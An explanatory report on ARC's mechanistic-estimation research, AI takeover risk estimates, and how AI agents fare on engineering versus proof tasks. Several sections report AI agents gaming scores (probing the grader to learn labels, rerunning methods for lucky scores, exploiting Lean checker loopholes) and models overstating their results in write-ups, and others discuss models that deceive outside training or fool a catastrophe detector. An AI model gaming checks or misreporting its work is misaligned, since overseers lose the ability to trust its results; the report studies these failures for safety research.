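| None | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1% of the true count, but the first correction made the estimate worse. An unfinished heuristic argument may be far off, with no indication of how far, whereas each step of a valid proof stays true whatever comes later.

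### The mean of a ReLU

The same approach works on a network. Suppose a random input z has a standard normal distribution and we want the average of ReLU(z). ReLU(z) is zero when z is negative, so the average is the integral of z times the normal density from 0 to infinity, which is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

We could also draw random values of z and average ReLU(z) over them. The variance of ReLU(z) is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, so the standard error after N draws is √(0.341/N). A standard error of 0.001 requires about 341,000 draws, while the calculation takes one line and has no sampling error.

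A second layer makes an exact calculation harder. An example is y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the ReLUs of two independent normal inputs. The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we assume it is normally distributed, we estimate the average of y as 0.329, which is 17% higher than the true value of 0.282. One reason for the error is that h₁ − h₂ is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative, while a normal distribution gives any single value a probability of zero.

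We can revise the estimate by using more than the mean and variance. Statisticians describe a distribution by a series of numbers called cumulants. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the later ones measure departures from a normal distribution. Including the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. Widening the network improves the estimate much more. If the second layer adds 128 such values and subtracts another 128, the estimate that simply assumes a normal distribution is only about 0.04% too high, because a sum of many independent values is close to normal.

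### Competing with sampling

Random sampling is a hard baseline to beat because it works equally well whatever the network computes. Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. ARC uses this as its standard. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well with about the same amount of computation. The estimator receives the network's parameters and an explanation of their structure, which may be about as long as the parameters.

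The explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC tests the estimator on randomly chosen questions, such as the average output when part of the input is fixed at random values, and the same explanation has to work for all of them. A second version of the conjecture requires a program to build the explanation during training, using an amount of compute comparable to the training itself.

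ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, so there are about a million possible cases, and a rough argument suggests an average output of 0. In a test of 100 cases, the output is 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 cases, keeps 0 for the rest, and gives about 0.0001, unless the explanation supplies a reason for the pattern. The rule is useful for a model that behaves well whenever people are likely to test it, because requiring a reason for the good behaviour gives us a chance of discovering that the reason doesn't apply elsewhere.

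ARC expects the largest gains over sampling where a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one. Somebody who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total. On a network whose behaviour is effectively random, ARC expects to do little better than sampling.

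### Random networks

ARC first met its standard on problems simpler than networks, described in its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026). One is to estimate what fraction of the possible variable settings satisfy a random 3SAT formula. Another is to estimate how often a random direction falls on the chosen side of all of several random planes.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then did the same for networks with random parameters and normally distributed inputs. Without running the network, their method starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out an approximate distribution for each layer from the one before, as in the two-layer example above. It also tracks cumulants that involve several nodes at once, because nodes in the same layer share inputs and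 so are not independent. Tracking cumulants up to order K makes the squared error shrink like 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of nodes per layer. With K = 3, doubling n cuts the squared error to an eighth.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough target accuracy, the best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but the experiments, which used ReLU, followed the predicted pattern. The theorem also averages the squared error over randomly chosen parameters, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network.

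In experiments on networks with 256 nodes per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they started to fall behind sampling at K = 4, the highest order tested. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had made little effort to optimise the code.

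The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it registered only when a value went above a threshold, and estimated how often that happened. With about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, their method had a typical error of under 30% for events with a probability of around two in a million. That many sample runs would have about a 1% chance of producing even one such event. The method beat every alternative tested until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer.

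Because the estimate changes smoothly with the parameters, gradient descent can also minimise it directly. Wu and colleagues used this to train a network with 8 nodes per layer to imitate a random network with 16. The method worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

In June 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve the method. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026), the first round uses networks with 256 nodes per layer and eight hidden layers, the depth at which the published method begins to perform poorly, and later rounds will offer at least $100,000 in prizes.

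### Trained networks

The method above works on random networks because random parameters keep each layer close to a normal distribution, so the low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. Deployed networks are trained, and training can create a node that responds only to a particular combination of many others. An estimator that drops the high-order cumulants would miss it.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the problem to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a rule that updates the explanation after each step of gradient descent, adding any structure that step created. ARC has a few ideas for such a rule, including treating the trained parameters as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but no working version.

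One reason to follow a network's training instead of studying the finished network is that the finished parameters may be impossible to interpret. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, analysing them would not help, but a record of how training produced them might. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer calls many of the group's thoughts on this half-baked and admits that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

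In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the final set of parameters. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. The 432-parameter network picks out the second-largest of ten numbers and is right about 95% of the time. Without any explanation of the network, a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy would be 10%, the rate for a random guess, while sampling a few hundred runs gives an estimate close to 95%.

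ARC's earlier work estimated the probability of very unlikely outputs from small language models. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity beat plain sampling, as Jacob Hilton explains in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Searching for inputs likely to produce the rare output worked better still. ARC then turned to random networks, where theory was easier. In mid-November 2026, the newest research post on ARC's website was still Winer's overview from June.

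### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says the group's plan rests on two bets.

The first bet is that every computational phenomenon has an explanation. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, physicists expect to find a reason, and in nearly every such case people have eventually found one. Christiano thinks the same is true of neural networks, which are larger than anything mathematicians have explained but not different in kind. He considers this bet very likely to succeed.

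The second is that finding the explanation takes not much more work than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians found and explained surprising patterns by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated patterns, so ARC hopes that it can also find the explanations. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not. The history of mathematics is only weak evidence for it, because it covers phenomena simple enough for people to notice. The plan also depends on this condition, since a developer could not use a method whose computation grew faster than that of training. Christiano says that ARC would give up on such a method.

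He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that a few years of ARC's work might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks the work is worth doing because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three.

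If the bets paid off, developers could predict how a model would behave on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Christiano's example is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Its answers in training give no sign of this, but an explanation of why they are true would include that belief, and so would imply that the answers become unreliable without it. In the example of the catastrophe with three conditions, if each condition becomes as common as one in a hundred after deployment, and they remain independent, the probability rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in a million. At ten million conversations a day, that is about ten catastrophes daily. A developer with the explanation could calculate this before release and then train the model to reduce the estimate.

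People would not be able to read the explanation. When asked what it would mean to explain a chess program, Christiano said the estimator would give a lower probability of winning in games where the program was not trying to win, but would never report that it was not trying. The estimator would also have to predict results more efficiently than playing the games out.

Most research on how networks work internally aims instead for a partial account that people can understand. For example, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire estimated that about 70% of the neurons in a sample from the language model GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that this could guarantee a complete picture, because harmless-looking neurons might do something dangerous in combination. ARC's standard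 would expose such a gap if it affected the quantity being estimated, but ARC's own methods have not yet met that standard, even on the 432-parameter network.

Christiano sees a significant probability that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, and so by some time in 2027. This timeline is unusually specific for a theoretical research programme, and the AlgZoo networks provide an obvious early test. The plan depends partly on AI systems doing much of ARC's technical work.

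### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plan. In 2025, with ARC's support, he wrote a series of posts about the obstacles. His main worry concerns facts that have no explanation inside a network. For example, the reason a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" lies in history, not in its parameters. An explanation of the network therefore has to include some patterns in the data as brute facts. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can also be included as a brute fact, the explanation won't show why the model behaves well, which was its purpose. Matolcsi knew of no principled way to decide which patterns can be treated as brute facts.

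He also asked how to direct the search for explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reaches anything about deception. A third problem is that a model's success can depend on things outside it, such as a search engine or the people it talks to. For example, "the vault's guard is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" explains why the camera shows one, but it is true both of a guard who protects the diamond and of one who tampers with the camera.

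Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system, including the value of a queen in chess, which it had earlier been willing to take as given. Only facts about outside data may go unexplained, and among those ARC prefers the simplest set from which the model's behaviour follows. A search for simple facts could choose "Obama follows Barack", but not "This model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano also thinks the problem of where to spend effort has largely gone away, because the explanation has to capture all the structure that training put into the network, and the estimator uses more computation to handle the remaining unstructured detail.

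This position is clearer and easier to refute than the one Matolcsi criticised. It resolves the worry about brute facts only if real training data can be described by facts much simpler than the model's behaviour, a condition ARC has not yet tested. Christiano acknowledges that it also makes the first part of the job harder, because ARC now has to explain everything a network has learned instead of a selected part. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail. Another ARC researcher had already agreed with him that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the question of brute facts.

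In the example of the guard and the diamond, ARC hopes to identify the real diamond as whatever normally causes the camera to show one, but Christiano says the argument that this should work is far from complete. If an AI system delegates its task to a new AI, ARC offers no guarantee about the new one.

### Safety from an estimate and safety from a proof

A proof of safety covers every allowed input, including those an attacker searches for, whereas an estimate gives the probability of an unsafe output when inputs come from a stated distribution. For a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs, a single bad input has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under random sampling, so an estimate would need an error below about 10⁻³⁰ to rule it out. A fast method this accurate for every network would also solve 3SAT quickly, which the hardness theorems make very unlikely. ARC's approach is therefore better suited to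 failures that are rare but not limited to a single input, especially those that a change in circumstances could make common.

An estimate can also be wrong because of an assumption that a proof would have to state explicitly. In the example with three conditions, the figure of 10⁻¹⁸ depends on the conditions being independent. If a single hidden cause triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. A heuristic argument presumes independence unless someone has pointed out a connection, and a scheming model would be the sort of system in which people had missed one.

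A small program like Lean's kernel can't check the explanation either. ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation, and gives a case where verification would be impractical. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual behaviour. A program that monitored the training can record that the network was an unlucky draw, but has no short way to prove this to anyone who didn't monitor it. People would therefore have to trust both the program that produced the explanation and the record of the training run. They could test the estimates against sampling, but only for events common enough to appear in the samples.

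Goodhart's law also applies if developers train against an estimate, because gradient descent can lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's mistakes. ARC hopes to build an estimator that stays accurate under this training, but has not done so for any trained network of practical size.

Like a proof, an estimate needs a precise statement of its target. ARC's simplest proposal is a catastrophe detector, a slow but careful AI system that examines an output and decides whether it is catastrophic. The estimator would predict how often the detector would raise an alarm, without running it on every output. But a model clever enough to fool the detector would get a low estimate even if it was dangerous. Christiano suggests asking how likely something would be to look horribly wrong if people investigated, perhaps after shutting down every AI system that could interfere. He thinks that answering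 such questions would solve most of the problem, but calls the result "far from bulletproof", because a model might take over in a way that no investigation would reveal.

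## How AI tools do on engineering tasks and on proof tasks

ARC's plan depends partly on AI systems doing much of its technical work, and the systems of 2026 are far better at some research tasks than at others. They settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but two of them could not match a training method that people had recently invented. The distinction between proof and engineering explains only part of this difference.

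### A speed record and a theorem

The goal of a popular engineering contest is to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible on a single A100, a common AI chip. The blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes giving this task to three AI models, which rewrote the training program to make it faster. In a comparable proof task, a person might write in Lean that gradient descent's loss curve is convex for step sizes up to 1.75/L, and an AI system would have to prove it.

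| | Speed record | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the goal stated in advance? | Yes, as an accuracy, a chip and a time | Yes, as a formal statement |
| What does one check cost? | Many training runs, because results vary | One run of the proof checker |
| Does partial progress earn credit? | Yes, even a 1% saving counts | Only if somebody states a weaker theorem |
| Does success carry over to other cases? | Only more experiments can tell | To every case the assumptions cover |

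Both goals are exact, so an AI system can work on either task for days without asking anyone whether it is making progress, but it can also cheat at both. According to the blog post's title, Claude Fable 5 came first at both the speed record and "specification gaming", which means scoring well in ways the task's designers did not intend. In Lean, an AI system can cheat by adding an assumption or weakening the theorem, so the checking tool in *AXLE* (2026) allows only three standard axioms and compares each file with a separate copy of the statement. To save time, the tool doesn't recheck everything from scratch, so a file that inserts unchecked statements directly could still pass. Lean's developers can fix such a loophole for all theorems at once, while every new engineering task needs its own rules against cheating.

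Checking an engineering result takes more runs than checking a proof because training is random. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Measuring the average to within about 0.01 points then takes 225 runs, or about 11 minutes at three seconds a run. It is not feasible to train a large language model 225 times to test a new optimiser. A proof checker gives the same result every time, so one run is enough.

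Partial progress is more useful on engineering tasks than on proof tasks. An agent can keep each improvement it finds, and a hundred successive 1% savings cut training time by 63%. A Lean proof with a missing step does not establish the theorem, and Lean doesn't measure how close the proof is to complete. An agent can split a theorem into lemmas and check each one, but the proved lemmas may not help prove the theorem. GPT-5 Pro's proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L was a complete proof of a weaker theorem, and it was useful only because people cared about that theorem too.

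### Research with a score

If researchers can score progress on an open problem with a number, agents can hill-climb, that is, make many changes and keep those that raise the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their problem was how to train a strong model (four billion parameters) using only labels from a weaker one (half a billion), which stands in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

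The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method recovered:

(accuracy of the trained model − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak model).

If the weak model were right 60% of the time and training on correct labels gave 80% accuracy, a method that reached 70% would score 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23, which would be 64.6% accuracy in this example. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, which would be 79.4% accuracy.

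The agents' ideas were mostly understandable. One method, which scored 0.75, checks whether examples that the strong model represents similarly have the same label. It then trains only on the more consistent half of the data.

When Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to maths and coding problems without redesigning them, the best one worked on both and the other worked only on maths. They also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, but here it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough, but the result still shows that a high score on small models does little to guarantee success on large ones.

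The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so an agent could learn the correct label for a question by changing its answer and seeing whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. On the maths task, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. The 0.97 figure comes from the preference task, which was the hardest of the three to cheat on, but the agents still chose their methods by looking at the test score.

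Anthropic's next study, published in August 2026, had better defences. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know there was one further test.

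A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 0% of the gaps would therefore rank below one that closed 10% of each. This makes it harder to rank highly by exploiting a single test.

On all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved on the untrained model in the hidden test. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to suggest ideas. On the seven behaviours these ideas covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

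The comparison favored the agents in two ways. They could try a method, see its score and try again, while the people submitted one idea and never saw its score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, so luck inflated it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The costs are easy to compare, though. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, at about $4 an hour each, plus the chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

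The claim that the methods preserved general ability is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a fall counted as clear only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The score for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by about 10 to 12 points in five cases.

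A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was a winning method. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had already had some safety training. Over 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score in simulated conversations to 65%, using only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scores 72%. The engineers needed only a judge, another AI model, that could recognise deception often enough to give a useful score. A proof would have required them to define deception in terms of the network's parameters.

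### Research that needs a new idea

AI tools can fall short on an engineering task even when they have a score to measure their progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated these results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

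Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar when it gave agents a hill-climbing research task without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. The winning programs combined techniques similar to published ones. Hill-climbing can make a lot of progress this way, and the agents in Anthropic's second study also combined known ideas. On flattery, for example, 98% of their methods followed a single approach from 2023.

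Research is even harder when nobody can supply a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for chips and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

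The agents did all the engineering without human help. They set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Reviewers confidently rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, close to the original authors' own, but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

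Lack of money or feedback does not explain the agents' failure. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the two runs used $1,130 and $1,235, and that one agent declared the project finished seven hours early. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A caveat can't repair a gap in a proof, and Lean would reject the attempt. A research paper has no comparable check, so an agent can keep improving the text without improving the research.

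Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent failed in nearly all the same ways. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

AI companies' internal figures also suggest that the kind of task matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a finished model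 to users.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might judge the work of similar models too generously. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Agents can evidently speed up a laboratory a great deal even if they can't yet carry out a whole research project. People still choose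 the projects and judge the results.

### Famous theorems

Mathematical research also needs new ideas, and AI systems have found some. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that every zero of a function closely tied to the prime numbers has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof found with the help of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional written proof, because a printed version would be too long for anyone to check. Lean's developers vouched for the proof the next day.

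In this case the goal takes one line to state, and the proof takes 17 million lines. The result also applies immediately to other problems, because mathematicians had already proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x ln x/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. For x = 1,000,000 this allows an error of about 550, and the actual error is about 130. The bound is now a theorem for every x from 2,657 upwards, with no further experiments needed.

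In early November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't work with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. Lean has checked this proof too. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through it and understood it, so AI proofs don't have to be as unreadable as the one for the Riemann hypothesis.

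In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about certain groups, and solutions to three of Erdős's problems. Another result settles how much volume a convex shape can have if its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. Ehrhart conjectured that the maximum in d dimensions is (d+1)^d/d!, which is 4.5 in the plane. Like the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture is easy to state exactly.

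Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in model use at OpenAI's public prices, an average of $200 each. People then worked with the model to write the manuscripts, and the model formalised every argument in Lean. The ten are a selection, and the $2,000 doesn't include problems the model failed to solve. Even so, the $200 average is less than a fifth of what either agent in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment spent on a rejected paper.

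The type of task only partly explains the difference in results. The proofs came from internal models that were probably stronger than the public ones used in the research experiments. Mathematicians had also spent decades choosing these problems and proving related results, so the models started with a precise question and many useful lemmas. The models in Epoch's experiments also had a precise goal, but they had much less theory to work from and had to run experiments to learn anything new.

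Because Lean checks proofs automatically, an AI system that writes in Lean can also try thousands of arguments and succeed if one is right, without anyone spending time on the wrong ones. This approach would be hopeless if people had to check every argument. Jang and Ryu had to find the errors in ChatGPT's arguments themselves. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* distinguishes systems that write in Lean, such as DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, from systems that write ordinary prose, which experts have to check.

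### What DeepMind proved about Signal

Verified software falls between engineering tasks and proof tasks because it requires both a working program and a proof that the program works. But someone first has to define what "works" means, and for real software that definition takes far more than one line.

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had verified the core of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, combines several AI models with human experts. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how the work proceeded:

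1. The researchers chose what to verify and prepared instructions for different types of agent, including some that write specifications and others that prove them.
2. Agents described in Lean how the processor executes each instruction, how memory works and how the Linux operating system runs a program.
3. People and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal statements.
4. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program behaves as specified.
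5. Agents audited the result and marked about 1% of it for people to examine.

The specifications cover how two people set up a shared secret, even if one is offline, and how the keys change during a conversation. An attacker who steals the keys on a phone today should not be able to read yesterday's messages, because the program has deleted yesterday's keys and they cannot be worked out from the stolen ones. If the attacker then loses access to the phone, new random keys should make later messages private again. The agents proved properties like these, and others about whether a message really comes from its apparent sender.

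Their proofs are about the machine code, the instructions that the processor executes, rather than the source code that programmers write. So a bug in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, can't invalidate the result. By contrast, the proof about gradient descent on a bowl covered only the algorithm on paper.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification and the 1% that the agents had marked, and relied on Lean to check the rest. If that means 1% of all the Lean code, they reviewed about 65,000 marked lines. Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) puts the part that people have to trust, the specifications and the description of the machine, at about 26,000 lines, with roughly 250 lines of proof for each of those lines. For the Riemann hypothesis the ratio is in the millions, though that statement also relies on definitions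 in Lean's library.

The researchers also tested whether the specifications could detect real mistakes. They put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. The test is useful because a specification that was too weak would have accepted the faulty code, but catching two bugs doesn't show that the specifications would catch every other one.

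The proofs cover only part of the Signal app and assume that the low-level cryptographic functions do what their descriptions state, so they don't show that Signal as a whole is secure. Tom's Hardware points out that they probably wouldn't reveal extra code that copied messages before encryption. DeepMind also had a head start, because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, said in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* that there was still "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

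### Twenty person-years for seL4

The whole project took four weeks. The usual comparison is with seL4, the small operating-system core that ARIA also cites. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that designing and writing the program took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20. Of those 20, 9 went into general tools and methods and 11 into the proof for seL4 itself. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and covered 8,700 lines of C. ARIA's figure of 27 person-years is higher, perhaps because it includes later proofs.

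The twenty years that Tom's Hardware gives for seL4 are the combined working time of a team, while the four weeks for Signal are calendar time. If 20 people had worked on Signal full-time, they would have done about a year and a half of work, still far less than seL4 needed. The tasks also differ. Klein and colleagues proved that seL4 always does what a full description of its behaviour requires, while DeepMind proved selected security properties. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, whereas DeepMind's proof covers the compiled code.

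Klein and colleagues needed about four person-months to write the main specification of seL4, a small fraction of the time they spent on the proof. By contrast, DeepMind's researchers, quoted by Tom's Hardware, found that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". AI had reduced the work of proving so much that the remaining human work was mostly deciding what to prove.

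*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about how programmers commonly choose what to verify. To test a library, a programmer often writes a short program that calls its functions in a fixed order, then feeds it random data. An agent can prove that this program never causes an error, but the proof covers only that order of calls, and other programs will use the library differently. For example, a proof that covers opening, reading and then closing a file doesn't rule out a crash when a program tries to read the file after closing it, though a user who sees the label "verified" could easily assume that it does.

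AI agents can't yet establish that their work is correct by checking it themselves. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Claude models wrote more than 44,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,000 lines of verified Rust code to build programs that check the answers of other automated reasoning tools. Independent checks caught several serious errors, all of which had passed the agents' own tests. One checker accepted a false proof. Another could print the wrong verdict even though its core had been proved correct, because the proof didn't cover the few lines that reported the answer. Discussing Signal in Xataka's report, Chaudhuri says nobody should want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be taking an exam it had set itself.

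### When the old program is the specification

Sometimes a precise specification already exists, because an older version of the program does the job correctly but slowly. The specification can then be

new(x) = old(x) for every input x,

and nobody has to decide what the program is for. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses this idea to combine proof with hill-climbing. An agent picks a function, writes a faster one and proves in Lean that the two always give the same result. If the proof fails, the agent can use Lean's error messages to revise the proof, the new function or both.

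On a standard collection of 189 small problems, agents produced 156 improvements with proofs. They also made 92 rewrites with proofs in 17 real projects, and each rewrite was faster than the function it replaced. The effect was smaller in tests of whole applications, which ran faster in 47 of 51 cases, by 12% on average.

This task combines the best features of both columns in the table. The agent earns partial credit for speed, and the proof guarantees that it didn't gain the speed by changing the program's results. An agent that is only tested could return stored answers for the test inputs, but that wouldn't satisfy the formula for every x. However, the proof covers only a Lean version of the program. Most real software is written in other languages, so agents first had to translate it, and only testing supports the accuracy of the translation. The old program may also contain bugs, which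 the new one must reproduce to match its results.

The method could help with training code, where a faster routine often has to give the same result as a slow one. It couldn't help find a better training algorithm, because a better algorithm is supposed to produce a different network.

### Is proof harder than engineering?

Proof is usually harder than engineering when both concern the same object. Klein and colleagues spent nine times as long proving the seL4 kernel correct as they did building it. An engineer can test within a week whether an optimiser trains a network faster, but the optimisation theorems that AI tools have proved mostly assume convex losses, which neural networks generally don't have. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced deception in small language models within two days, but nobody can yet express the claim that a model never deceives as a theorem.

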